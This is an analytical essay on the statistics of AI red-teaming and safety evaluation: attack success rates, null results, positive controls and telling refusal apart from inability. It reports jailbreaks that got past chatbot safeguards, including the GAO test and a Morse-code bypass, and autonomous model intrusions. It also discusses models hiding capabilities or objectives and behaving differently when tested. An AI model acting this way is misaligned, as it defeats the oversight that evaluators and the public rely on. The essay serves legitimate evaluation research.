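An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). Newer versions may well refuse more requests, but that is no reason to think they are less capable, because the same update can make a model better at chemistry and at refusing chemistry questions.

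Of the three claims, the test firmly supports detection. Investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms and obtained information that could assist an attack, and the lack of a baseline doesn't weaken that finding. The test doesn't identify a capability to make a novice dangerous, because it had no novices or comparison group, and investigators tested each chatbot only once. GAO agreed that it had too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for ranking the platforms. The test also doesn't exclude any capability. Three of the four chatbots suggested when to attack, but that doesn't show that the fourth was unable to.

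### Which ability produced the result

Suppose a chatbot has produced an attack plan that experts consider workable. It may be able to design an attack, including the parts that no published source covers, or it may only be able to compile published material for someone who asks the right questions. A model can have both abilities, so to make these explanations mutually exclusive, let i mean "it can design" and j mean "it can compile but not design".

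Let D be the result, here the workable plan. Bayes' rule gives P(i|D) = P(i) P(D|i) / P(D), and the same for j. Dividing one by the other removes P(D):

P(i|D)/P(j|D) = [P(i)/P(j)] × [P(D|i)/P(D|j)].

The left side is the odds between the two explanations after the test. The first bracket is the odds before the test, and the last bracket is the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of model would produce the plan equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

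The table uses invented numbers and adds the possibility that the chatbot can do neither. After getting the plan, testers give the chatbot a problem with no published answer, and it solves the problem. The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once we know which explanation is true.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of producing the plan | Probability after the plan | Chance of solving the new problem | Probability after both |
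|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can design | 10% | 90% | 19% | 60% | 75% |
| It can only compile | 40% | 90% | 76% | 5% | 25% |
| It can do neither | 50% | 5% | 5% | 1% | Under 1% |

The plan nearly rules out a chatbot that can neither design nor compile. It raises the probability of the design ability from 10 to 19 per cent, but it raises the probability of mere compiling by the same factor. The odds therefore remain 1 to 4, and the plan does not help distinguish design from mere compiling. Solving the new problem has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, and moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of design.

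A broad red team might set such a problem by luck. To set one on purpose, someone has to have both explanations in mind and look for a task on which they predict different results. This is most of the work of designing a hazard-specific evaluation.

A broad red-teaming campaign can produce hundreds of results, and in principle weak evidence adds up. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each give a combined ratio of about 6. In practice, red-team findings tend to come in clusters of near-copies, and nobody knows the ratio for most of them, so collecting more may not help, because findings with a ratio of 1 add no evidence.

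### What attack success rates measure

OpenAI told GAO that three ChatGPT responses fell short of the company's policies. The success rate can correctly be given as below 1 per cent of the 325 responses reviewed or as 100 per cent of goals, since GAO had one goal for ChatGPT and achieved it.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. One drug's two-year survival rate, for example, should not be compared with another's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its own underlying probability.

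Repeated sampling can make a comparison between attack methods incoherent. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for one method and 31 per cent for a rival. But the first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and was counted as successful if any of them succeeded, while the rival got only one response. If a single response succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent responses succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1 per cent and K is 392, that probability is 98 per cent.

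Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone, using Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, and 160 prompts from another study. In that study, sending each prompt once had succeeded 31 per cent of the time. When they drew 50 responses to each unmodified prompt at a higher randomness setting, at least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88 per cent, although with a different judge. Much of what looks like an attacker's skill may therefore be the result of repeated attempts.

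How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. Suppose a model complies with 20 per cent of requests on average. If it always complies with two prompts in ten and never with the rest, trying each prompt 50 times still succeeds on only 20 per cent of them. If it complies with every prompt a fifth of the time, 50 tries will succeed at least once on practically all of them. In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that more random settings mostly left the single-try rate near 20 per cent but spread the successes over more prompts, so the best-of-49 rate rose.

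Validity can fail because of the prompts. In the set of 160, one supposedly harmful prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. It can also fail because of the judge. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If a serious output occurs in 1 per cent of attempts (α = 1 per cent), a judge with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent is expected to report success in about 5.9 per cent of attempts, 0.9 per cent correctly and 4.95 per cent wrongly. Roughly five in six of the reported successes are therefore false.

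Even a perfectly measured success rate would mostly reflect a model's safeguards, because a model has to comply before it can show any ability. For example, an expert model might comply with 1 per cent of dangerous requests and answer correctly 90 per cent of the time when it does, while a weaker model complies with 50 per cent and is correct 10 per cent of the time. Their success rates are 1 and 50 per cent if the judge counts compliance, and 0.9 and 5 per cent if the judge counts only correct answers. The weaker model looks more dangerous on both measures, although an attacker who got past the safeguards would much prefer the expert one.

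The security company Gray Swan introduces its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as a record of tests for "harmful capabilities", but the tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks are called "misuse safeguards" and measure the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4 per cent on the chemical benchmark and 2.9 per cent on the biological one, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. These scores suggest that Astra's safeguards held better against Gray Swan's attacks, but they don't show which model knows more chemistry.

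Per-attempt success rates also don't show how a patient attacker would fare. At 1.4 per cent per attempt, an attacker who tries 50 times for the same goal could have anywhere from a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the same few requests always get through and the rest always fail, to about 51 per cent, if every request has an equal chance. The attacker's skill matters too. In Gray Swan's public competition that month, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke a model at least once, producing 157,308 breaks in total, or about 133 each on average. The overall rate of 2.8 per cent per attempt therefore averages over people with very different results.

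Scale's study, which covers only cybersecurity, has the same limitation. In September 2026 the company sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. A language model counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The model with the most violations, whose weights anyone can download, produced them on 44 per cent of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and two stayed under 1 per cent. A low rate is not good evidence that a model is bad at hacking, and Oathout and colleagues don't claim that it is. They recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, with cyber experts to judge what the agents build.

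Gray Swan and Scale both sell testing, so they have a commercial interest in persuading people that models need more of it. That is a reason to want independent replication, but the limits described here would apply no matter who produced the figures.

### When the output is the dangerous act

There is a good case against this caution when the harmful output is itself the dangerous act. If a model writes an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system, and the program takes over a fresh copy of the target, the test shows that the model can produce a working exploit for that target. The tester doesn't need a theory of what the model knows. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism, describing it as a kind of "existence proof". Real incidents can also provide this proof. Tom's Guide recounts that OpenAI's autonomous models carried out intrusions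 affecting the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, which showed without a benchmark that the models could carry out some intrusions.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the strength of this evidence. Let ε be the probability that the test reports a reproduced success when the model cannot produce the output. The likelihood ratio in favour of the capability is then 1/ε. This assumes that a capable model always passes. If it would pass only half the time, the ratio is 0.5/ε, which is still large when ε is small.

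Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the capability, or odds of 1 to 9. If ε is 1 per cent, a reproduced success multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the probability to about 92 per cent. If ε is 30 per cent, which is plausible for a careless judge of written plans, the probability rises only to about 27 per cent. A working exploit is therefore much more convincing than a written plan. Running the program on a clean machine removes most of the judge's errors, but nobody can safely test a plan for a bombing by carrying it out.

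Reproducing a result lowers ε only if it removes the source of error. If two independent checks each go wrong 5 per cent of the time, both go wrong 0.25 per cent of the time. But if the tester accidentally left the server's password in the instructions, the exploit will work on every repetition and the model will look capable. Having a second tester rebuild the target from scratch is more likely to expose this mistake than rerunning the test a hundred times.

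A reproduced exploit identifies a capability, even if a broad red team found the exploit without looking for it. But it identifies only the ability to exploit that flaw, on that target, with the tools and hints the tester supplied. An exploit that works every time on one server is weak evidence of how often the model could take over a whole network.

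## What an unsuccessful search proves

A reproduced exploit shows that a model can do at least what it did in that exploit. Evaluators often have to interpret a search that found nothing dangerous. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite published examples of such results. One study reports no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives a share of 0.0 per cent and states that the model made no attempt to get around an automatic review. Reichherzer and colleagues object that "zero is not a rate". A model with 2,800 clean runs might fail once in 3,000 runs, once in a million, or never.

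In a single-author preprint, Kaur applies existing statistical methods to AI tests and calculates which claims a clean result can support, given the size of the test. Kaur does not claim any new mathematics.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used AdvBench set, and gets no harmful output. If each request independently has a probability p of producing harmful output, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. When p is 1 per cent, a clean run is very unlikely, with a chance of about 0.5 per cent. When p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 59 per cent, so the tester should expect a clean run.

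To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, set the chance of a clean run to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 article in a medical journal. For 520 prompts the bound is about 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, and for the 2,800 clean runs it is about 0.11 per cent.

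The tester can state such a bound with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have produced a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is lower, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The bound may also be too high to reassure anyone. At a rate of 0.57 per cent, a million similar requests would produce 5,700 harmful answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

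### How far a clean result should move a belief

A bound on the rate doesn't say how much safer the model now looks. For that, the tester has to compare two hypotheses. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. After n clean, independent trials the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable model. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, a dangerous model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one that produces it once in 2,000. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 to 44 per cent. The change is small because both models would probably pass the test, the dangerous one 59 per cent of the time and the acceptable one 77 per cent.

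If the dangerous model's failure rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable model's is 0.5 per cent, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of about 1/14, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50 to 7 per cent. Clean results therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but little about rare ones. The table shows how many clean prompts Kaur calculates are needed for various purposes. Where the calculation needs an acceptable model, its failure rate is half the dangerous model's.

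| What the evaluator wants | Dangerous model's rate: 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To have a dangerous model pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| To cut the odds of danger tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To cut the odds of danger a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

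The hundredfold row suits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times worse than needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Such a regulator should approve the release only once the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the practical maximum, which makes the whole last column unattainable. Some failures may be rarer still. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a model with good safety training might produce an unsafe output.

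These figures depend heavily on what counts as acceptable. If an acceptable model never produced the harm, the hundredfold row would need only about half as many prompts. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous rate because that is the improvement safety reports most often claim. At high rates, this choice has the odd consequence that a single harmful output can count in the model's favour. Kaur correctly stresses that at a rate of 1 per cent, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. But a dangerous model would have produced about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three, so seeing only one also suggests that the model is acceptable. This makes sense for offensive jokes, but where one answer could contribute to a catastrophe, a model that gives that answer once in 200 tries isn't acceptable.

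### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a dangerous model that produces a harmful output on 1 prompt in 100 would rarely pass. None is big enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a dangerous model would get through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a harmful output 73 per cent of the time, and through the largest suite, which has 2,100 items, about one time in eight.

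Comparing two models is harder. If one has a harm rate of 1 per cent and the other 0.5 per cent, the suites would have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

Kaur didn't run the suites on any model. In the calculations, the suites differ only in their number of items, and the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too readily, while the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. So both ends of the range from 15 to 59 per cent come from tests that don't measure how often a model gives harmful help. Kaur acknowledges all this. The audit is best read as a calculation of what tests of these sizes could show, and it is convincing because the shortfall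 for rare harms is so large that a moderate error in the assumed rates wouldn't change the conclusion.

A bigger test wouldn't help if its prompts were unlike the ones the model will receive. By one measure of wording, the prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 requests from ordinary users. But attackers aren't ordinary users, and Kaur points out that the test prompts could still be close to real attacks. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

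### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume that trials are independent, and test prompts usually aren't. Their writers often produce them from templates, so a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives roughly 2 per cent in place of 0.57. (Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for formal reporting.)

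Repeated answers to the same prompt have the same problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses each. Anthropic counted four prompts as failures, and on one of them the model responded harmfully about half the time. The 1,640 responses are not independent trials. The report also doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can estimate how many prompts lead to harmful answers but not how often a user would receive one.

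The correlation is even stronger in expert red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred prompts chooses each one based on the replies so far, and if she misunderstands the problem at the start, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester who has learned nothing from the first attempt. If an evaluator misuses this mathematics to make a model look safe, Kaur thinks the most likely method is to count the hundred prompts separately.

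But one failed campaign can provide far more evidence than one clean prompt. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the probability of danger falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. With the earlier rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same amount of evidence.

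A failed campaign's value as evidence comes from the gap between its success rates against dangerous and acceptable models. If both rates are 90 per cent, a failure provides no evidence. If they are 90 and 85 per cent, five independent failures together provide 2.92 bits, slightly less than a single failure of the better campaign. Kaur made up these rates as an illustration, but a red team that counts any rule-breaking as a success may well resemble the poor campaign, since it will succeed against nearly every model.

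A broad red team has a different difficulty when it finds nothing about one particular hazard. Say there is a one in five chance that its members seriously try to have the model attack a network, and that they would succeed half the time with a capable model. Then q₁ is 10 per cent. Even if the team never raises a false alarm, its silence about network attacks has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers a 50 per cent belief to 47. A specialist team with a q₁ of 90 per cent would lower it to 9 per cent. (How to split a limited budget over several hazards is a separate question.)

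### Positive controls

All of this requires a value for q₁, which evaluators can't get from the tested model. They can estimate it by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and counting how often they succeed. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report the success rate.

Software testers use positive controls for the same reason. *Doc2Harness* (2026) tests harnesses, the programs that let a coding model read files and run commands. In one test, the harness passes if it keeps the contents of a file outside the working folder from reaching the model. But it would also pass if the file could not be read at all, so the benchmark has a control that reads the same file by a different route. If the control fails, a pass doesn't show that the harness blocked access, and the benchmark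 records it as a failure.

For AI capabilities, one success with the control isn't enough, because q₁ is a rate. If a team runs its campaign ten times on the control and succeeds every time, the campaign might still miss up to 26 per cent of the time, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. With a q₀ of 10 per cent, a failed campaign then has a guaranteed likelihood ratio of only about 0.29, compared with 0.11 in Kaur's example. Running ten full campaigns against a model that nobody plans to release would be a large expense.

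A control model far above the threshold is easy to catch, so it makes the test look more sensitive than it is for a model just above the threshold. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested, in which case the q₁ measured on the control will be too high for that model. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because evaluators need a model they know is acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit is cautious because it makes a clean result weaker evidence.

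### A low rate is not a low capability

A low rate of harmful outputs, like a low attack success rate, may reflect refusal rather than a lack of ability. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore have to keep refusals from causing the low rate, and adding more prompts will not do that.

The number of prompts may matter less than Kaur's table suggests, because two groups have made progress on estimating the rates of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. If testers could detect rare harms with far fewer trials, Kaur's argument that some harms are too rare to test for would need revising.

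Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which failed to get a harmful answer once may still have a small probability of getting one. They call this its elicitation probability. If n users send prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If every prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test with 900 prompts would have a 9 per cent chance of producing at least one, while a test with 90,000 would almost certainly do so. In practice, a few prompts account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they could measure these probabilities in a small sample and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

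"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote the prompts, which asked for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Of the forecasts about misuse, 86 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, but determined attackers do adapt.

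Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt after a developer has trained it to avoid the failure. Their method, ALE, uses both the trained model and the version from before the training. At each step of writing an answer, ALE reverses the change that the training made to the probabilities of the next word fragment, then keeps moving them in the same direction, beyond the original model's probabilities, until failures are common. The researchers count the failures at that point, use the probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes, and follow that trend back to the trained model.

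In one case, the researchers had trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures. With about 1,000 labelled answers and a preliminary scan that took little compute, ALE could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000 for versions of this model. In 37 of 41 test cases, its estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly.

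This doesn't contradict Kaur's mathematics, because ALE learns from failures in an altered model rather than from clean runs. But it undermines the practical advice to give up on testing for rare harms, at least for a developer who has both versions of the model and can see all its probabilities. Both methods, however, estimate how often a named failure will occur under given conditions. A hacker who gives the model better tools changes those conditions, so neither forecast applies.

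### What a null result says about incapability

Kaur claims that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on whether a model is capable of producing an output, "whatever n is". This seems to conflict with Kaur's claim that a single failed campaign can change the odds ninefold.

The pessimistic and optimistic claims don't conflict, because they concern different hypotheses. In the pessimistic claim, a model is capable if some elicitation procedure, including one nobody has invented, could get it to produce the output. In the optimistic claim, a model is dangerous if this particular campaign would succeed against it nine times in ten. A failed campaign is strong evidence that this campaign can't usually break the model, but it leaves partly open whether some other method would work.

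How open depends on how many capable models are out of the campaign's reach. Suppose the campaign would succeed nine times in ten against 80 per cent of capable models and never against the other 20 per cent, because they need a technique that the team doesn't know. Assume also that it never raises a false alarm. A capable model then survives one campaign with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28,

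and an incapable model always survives. From even odds, one null result lowers the probability that the model is capable to 22 per cent. Five independent null results lower it to 17 per cent, and it stays there however often the team repeats the campaign.

So Kaur's pessimistic claim is right if nearly all capable models are out of reach. That is roughly true when chat prompts are used to test for network attacks, which need a command line and hours of work. The claim is too pessimistic for a well-equipped team that concentrates on one hazard. "Whatever n is" is also too strong if a capable model has some fixed chance of answering each prompt. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the model has only a 1 per cent chance of producing no harmful output across 4,603 independent prompts.

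An ordinary positive control doesn't measure the out-of-reach share. Evaluators know that the control is capable because someone has already elicited the ability, so known techniques can reach it. The 20 per cent is therefore partly a judgement about how much better elicitation could become. Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have. Specifying the actor also helps, because the claim then covers only what that actor could do. A technique that takes a laboratory a year to develop doesn't matter to a claim about an untrained person with 24 hours and $500 of computation.

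### Whether tests can put a ceiling on a capability

Researchers disagree about whether evaluators can ever justify treating the out-of-reach share as small. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out the model's best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it first exploited only 5 per cent of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. After a project called Naptime improved its scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools and works in steps, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when given several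 attempts.

This case shows why a null result needs a positive control, but the evaluators may not have had one available. If no model had yet done well with the original scaffolding, they could easily have attributed the poor results to the models rather than the scaffolding.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue more generally that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. In Kaur's terms, q₁ equals q₀, so no amount of testing changes the odds. They apply this to hidden objectives, to early signs that a system might escape human control, and to "bounded catastrophic capability". They also say that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow bounds on a capability, and it isn't clear whether "can't take over a small company's network" is narrow enough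 to qualify. According to their table of claims, behaviour can establish the presence of a capability but not the absence of hidden objectives or deception. The table has no row for the absence of a capability.

The argument seems strong for hidden objectives, which may never affect what a model does until circumstances change. It is weaker for misuse, because a criminal has to get the ability out of the model by some method, and testers can in principle use the same method. The argument would apply in full only if the model hid its ability from testers and then used it for the criminal. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to also examine the model's internals, though they concede that the techniques aren't mature enough to settle the matter.

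*Safety Cases* (2024) argues that an argument from inability can be strong if the developer demonstrates a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Sometimes no test is necessary. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that GPT-2's architecture and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. But *Safety Cases* predicts that arguments from inability will weaken as AI systems become more capable, because systems that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

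Developers try to build the margin into their tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing a pass condition that indicates the model is still some distance below the threshold, measured in months or in the computation used to build models. For instance, evaluators can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, since they can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon.

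An easy test of this kind is more useful than a hard one for ruling out a capability. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it. A model that fails only at the last step of a full attack, however, may succeed if given one hint. This fits Burden's view that evaluators have to infer ability from performance at known levels of difficulty. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model which narrowly fails every component might pick up the missing skills from examples in its prompt, which is a reason to want clear failures. More capable models fail fewer easy tests, so evaluators can use this argument least often for the most capable models.

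*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers criticism like Barnett and Thiergart's by recommending that people treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. This is sensible, but it accepts their main point, since someone still has to judge how far the model's true capability might exceed the lower bound. The gap can be large, as when GPT-4 Turbo's score rose twentyfold without any change to the model.

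Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse. Evaluators only need to find what a human attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. They may have advantages over the attacker, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. Evaluators lose their advantage if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it. It therefore seems possible to rule out some misuse by amateurs if the model stays under its developer's control, and both sides of the dispute can accept this.

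Barnett and Thiergart (2024) thought existing evaluations fell well short of this standard. In *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on comments from more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues agreed that tests in general were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". They mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release. Amateurs can use Morse code, so even the narrower claim that amateurs could not get such instructions from the system would have been false.

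A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability also goes out of date. Once somebody publishes a better way of eliciting a model's abilities, amateurs can use it too, and evaluators have to repeat the test even if the model hasn't changed.

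## Telling refusal apart from inability

A search can also find nothing because the model declined to answer. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If a red team asked both to break into a network, Fable might refuse and Mythos might succeed. Someone who tested only Fable could easily conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

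A weak answer is just as hard to interpret. The model may not know more, the tester may have asked badly, or the developer may have trained the model to leave out the dangerous parts. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends this last approach. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants models to help with legitimate questions about biology and cybersecurity while withholding operational details, and considers a flat refusal rarely appropriate. This is probably good for users, but it makes testing harder, because a knowledgeable model trained this way and an ignorant one may both become vague where the details matter.

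### Able or unable, willing or refusing

The table shows what a tester is likely to get from one dangerous request, depending on the model.

| | Willing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Able | A working answer | A refusal, or an answer without the important details |
| Unable | A wrong or vague answer | A refusal, or a vague answer |

Red-teaming the released product can identify a model that is both able and willing to do a dangerous task, as long as somebody checks the answers. It can't distinguish a model that refuses but could do the task from one that refuses and couldn't. If the refusal takes the form of a vague answer, it can't distinguish either of them from a model that tried and failed. Running a benchmark on the released product has the same problem, which is easy to overlook because the score counts all three cases as failures. A test of refusals shows only whether a model is willing,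 so testers have to get the refusing models to try the task to find out which are able.

Suppose a product would refuse a certain request 98 per cent of the time if it were able to help and 95 per cent of the time if it weren't. A refusal would then be almost no evidence of ability, since the likelihood ratio is 98/95, or about 1.03. The ratio could well be above 1 in practice, because developers may make a system decline hacking or biology tasks for the general public when they find it very capable in those areas, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

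Sending more requests helps less when the product refuses most of them. If it answers 2 per cent of 1,000 requests, the tester has only 20 answers from which to judge its ability. Even if all 20 are wrong, a success rate of up to 14 per cent is still plausible, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The 20 answers also aren't a fair sample, because the requests that got through were probably vaguer or milder than the rest and may not have needed the ability in question.

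### What refusal rates measure

Some tests are designed to measure refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, but like Gray Swan's attack success rates, it doesn't measure how much a model knows about chemistry or hacking.

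Anthropic's paper defines a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, "rather than measuring specific capabilities". The evaluator checks whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

The paper argues that refusal rates are an incomplete measure even of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, even though a person in crisis needs support and a way to reach human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

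Single-prompt tests can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

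Like repeated attempts, a longer conversation raises the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Gradual persuasion could raise it further, because each reply makes the next one easier to get. The longer test is a better measure of what a persistent user can get, but not of the model's ability.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Testers use elicitation to rule out every explanation for a poor result except inability. They usually begin with better prompts, which take the least effort. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. On a test of French vocabulary, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional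 translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

Better prompts remove misunderstandings and some refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester could fix that by changing one sentence. But there may be a better prompt that nobody has tried. A jailbreak may also make the answer worse, for instance if it has the model speak as a fictional character who wouldn't know the details.

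Tools and agent software prevent failures that occur because the model has no way to act. Better software caused GPT-4 Turbo's sharp improvement on buffer overflows. But tools also cause failures. Teams in a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 had significant operational problems, which Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, attributed partly to the product and its tools. Testers can catch some of these faults by reading the records of failed attempts or by doing the task themselves with the same tools, but they can't know what better software would add.

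Giving a model more attempts removes failures caused by bad luck, and giving it more computation removes those caused by running out of time. Neither helps if the model always refuses. If it does try, evaluators still don't know how well it would do with a larger budget. If its success rate is 10 per cent with $10 of computation, 20 per cent with $100 and 30 per cent with $1,000, there is no particular reason to expect the rise to stop at $1,000. Evaluators should report all three results so readers can see whether performance was still improving at the largest budget.

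A developer can deal with refusal directly by testing a version of the model without refusal training and with the filters switched off, as is common in cyber tests. But this version may still refuse occasionally, or it may be less capable than the finished product because it has missed other training.

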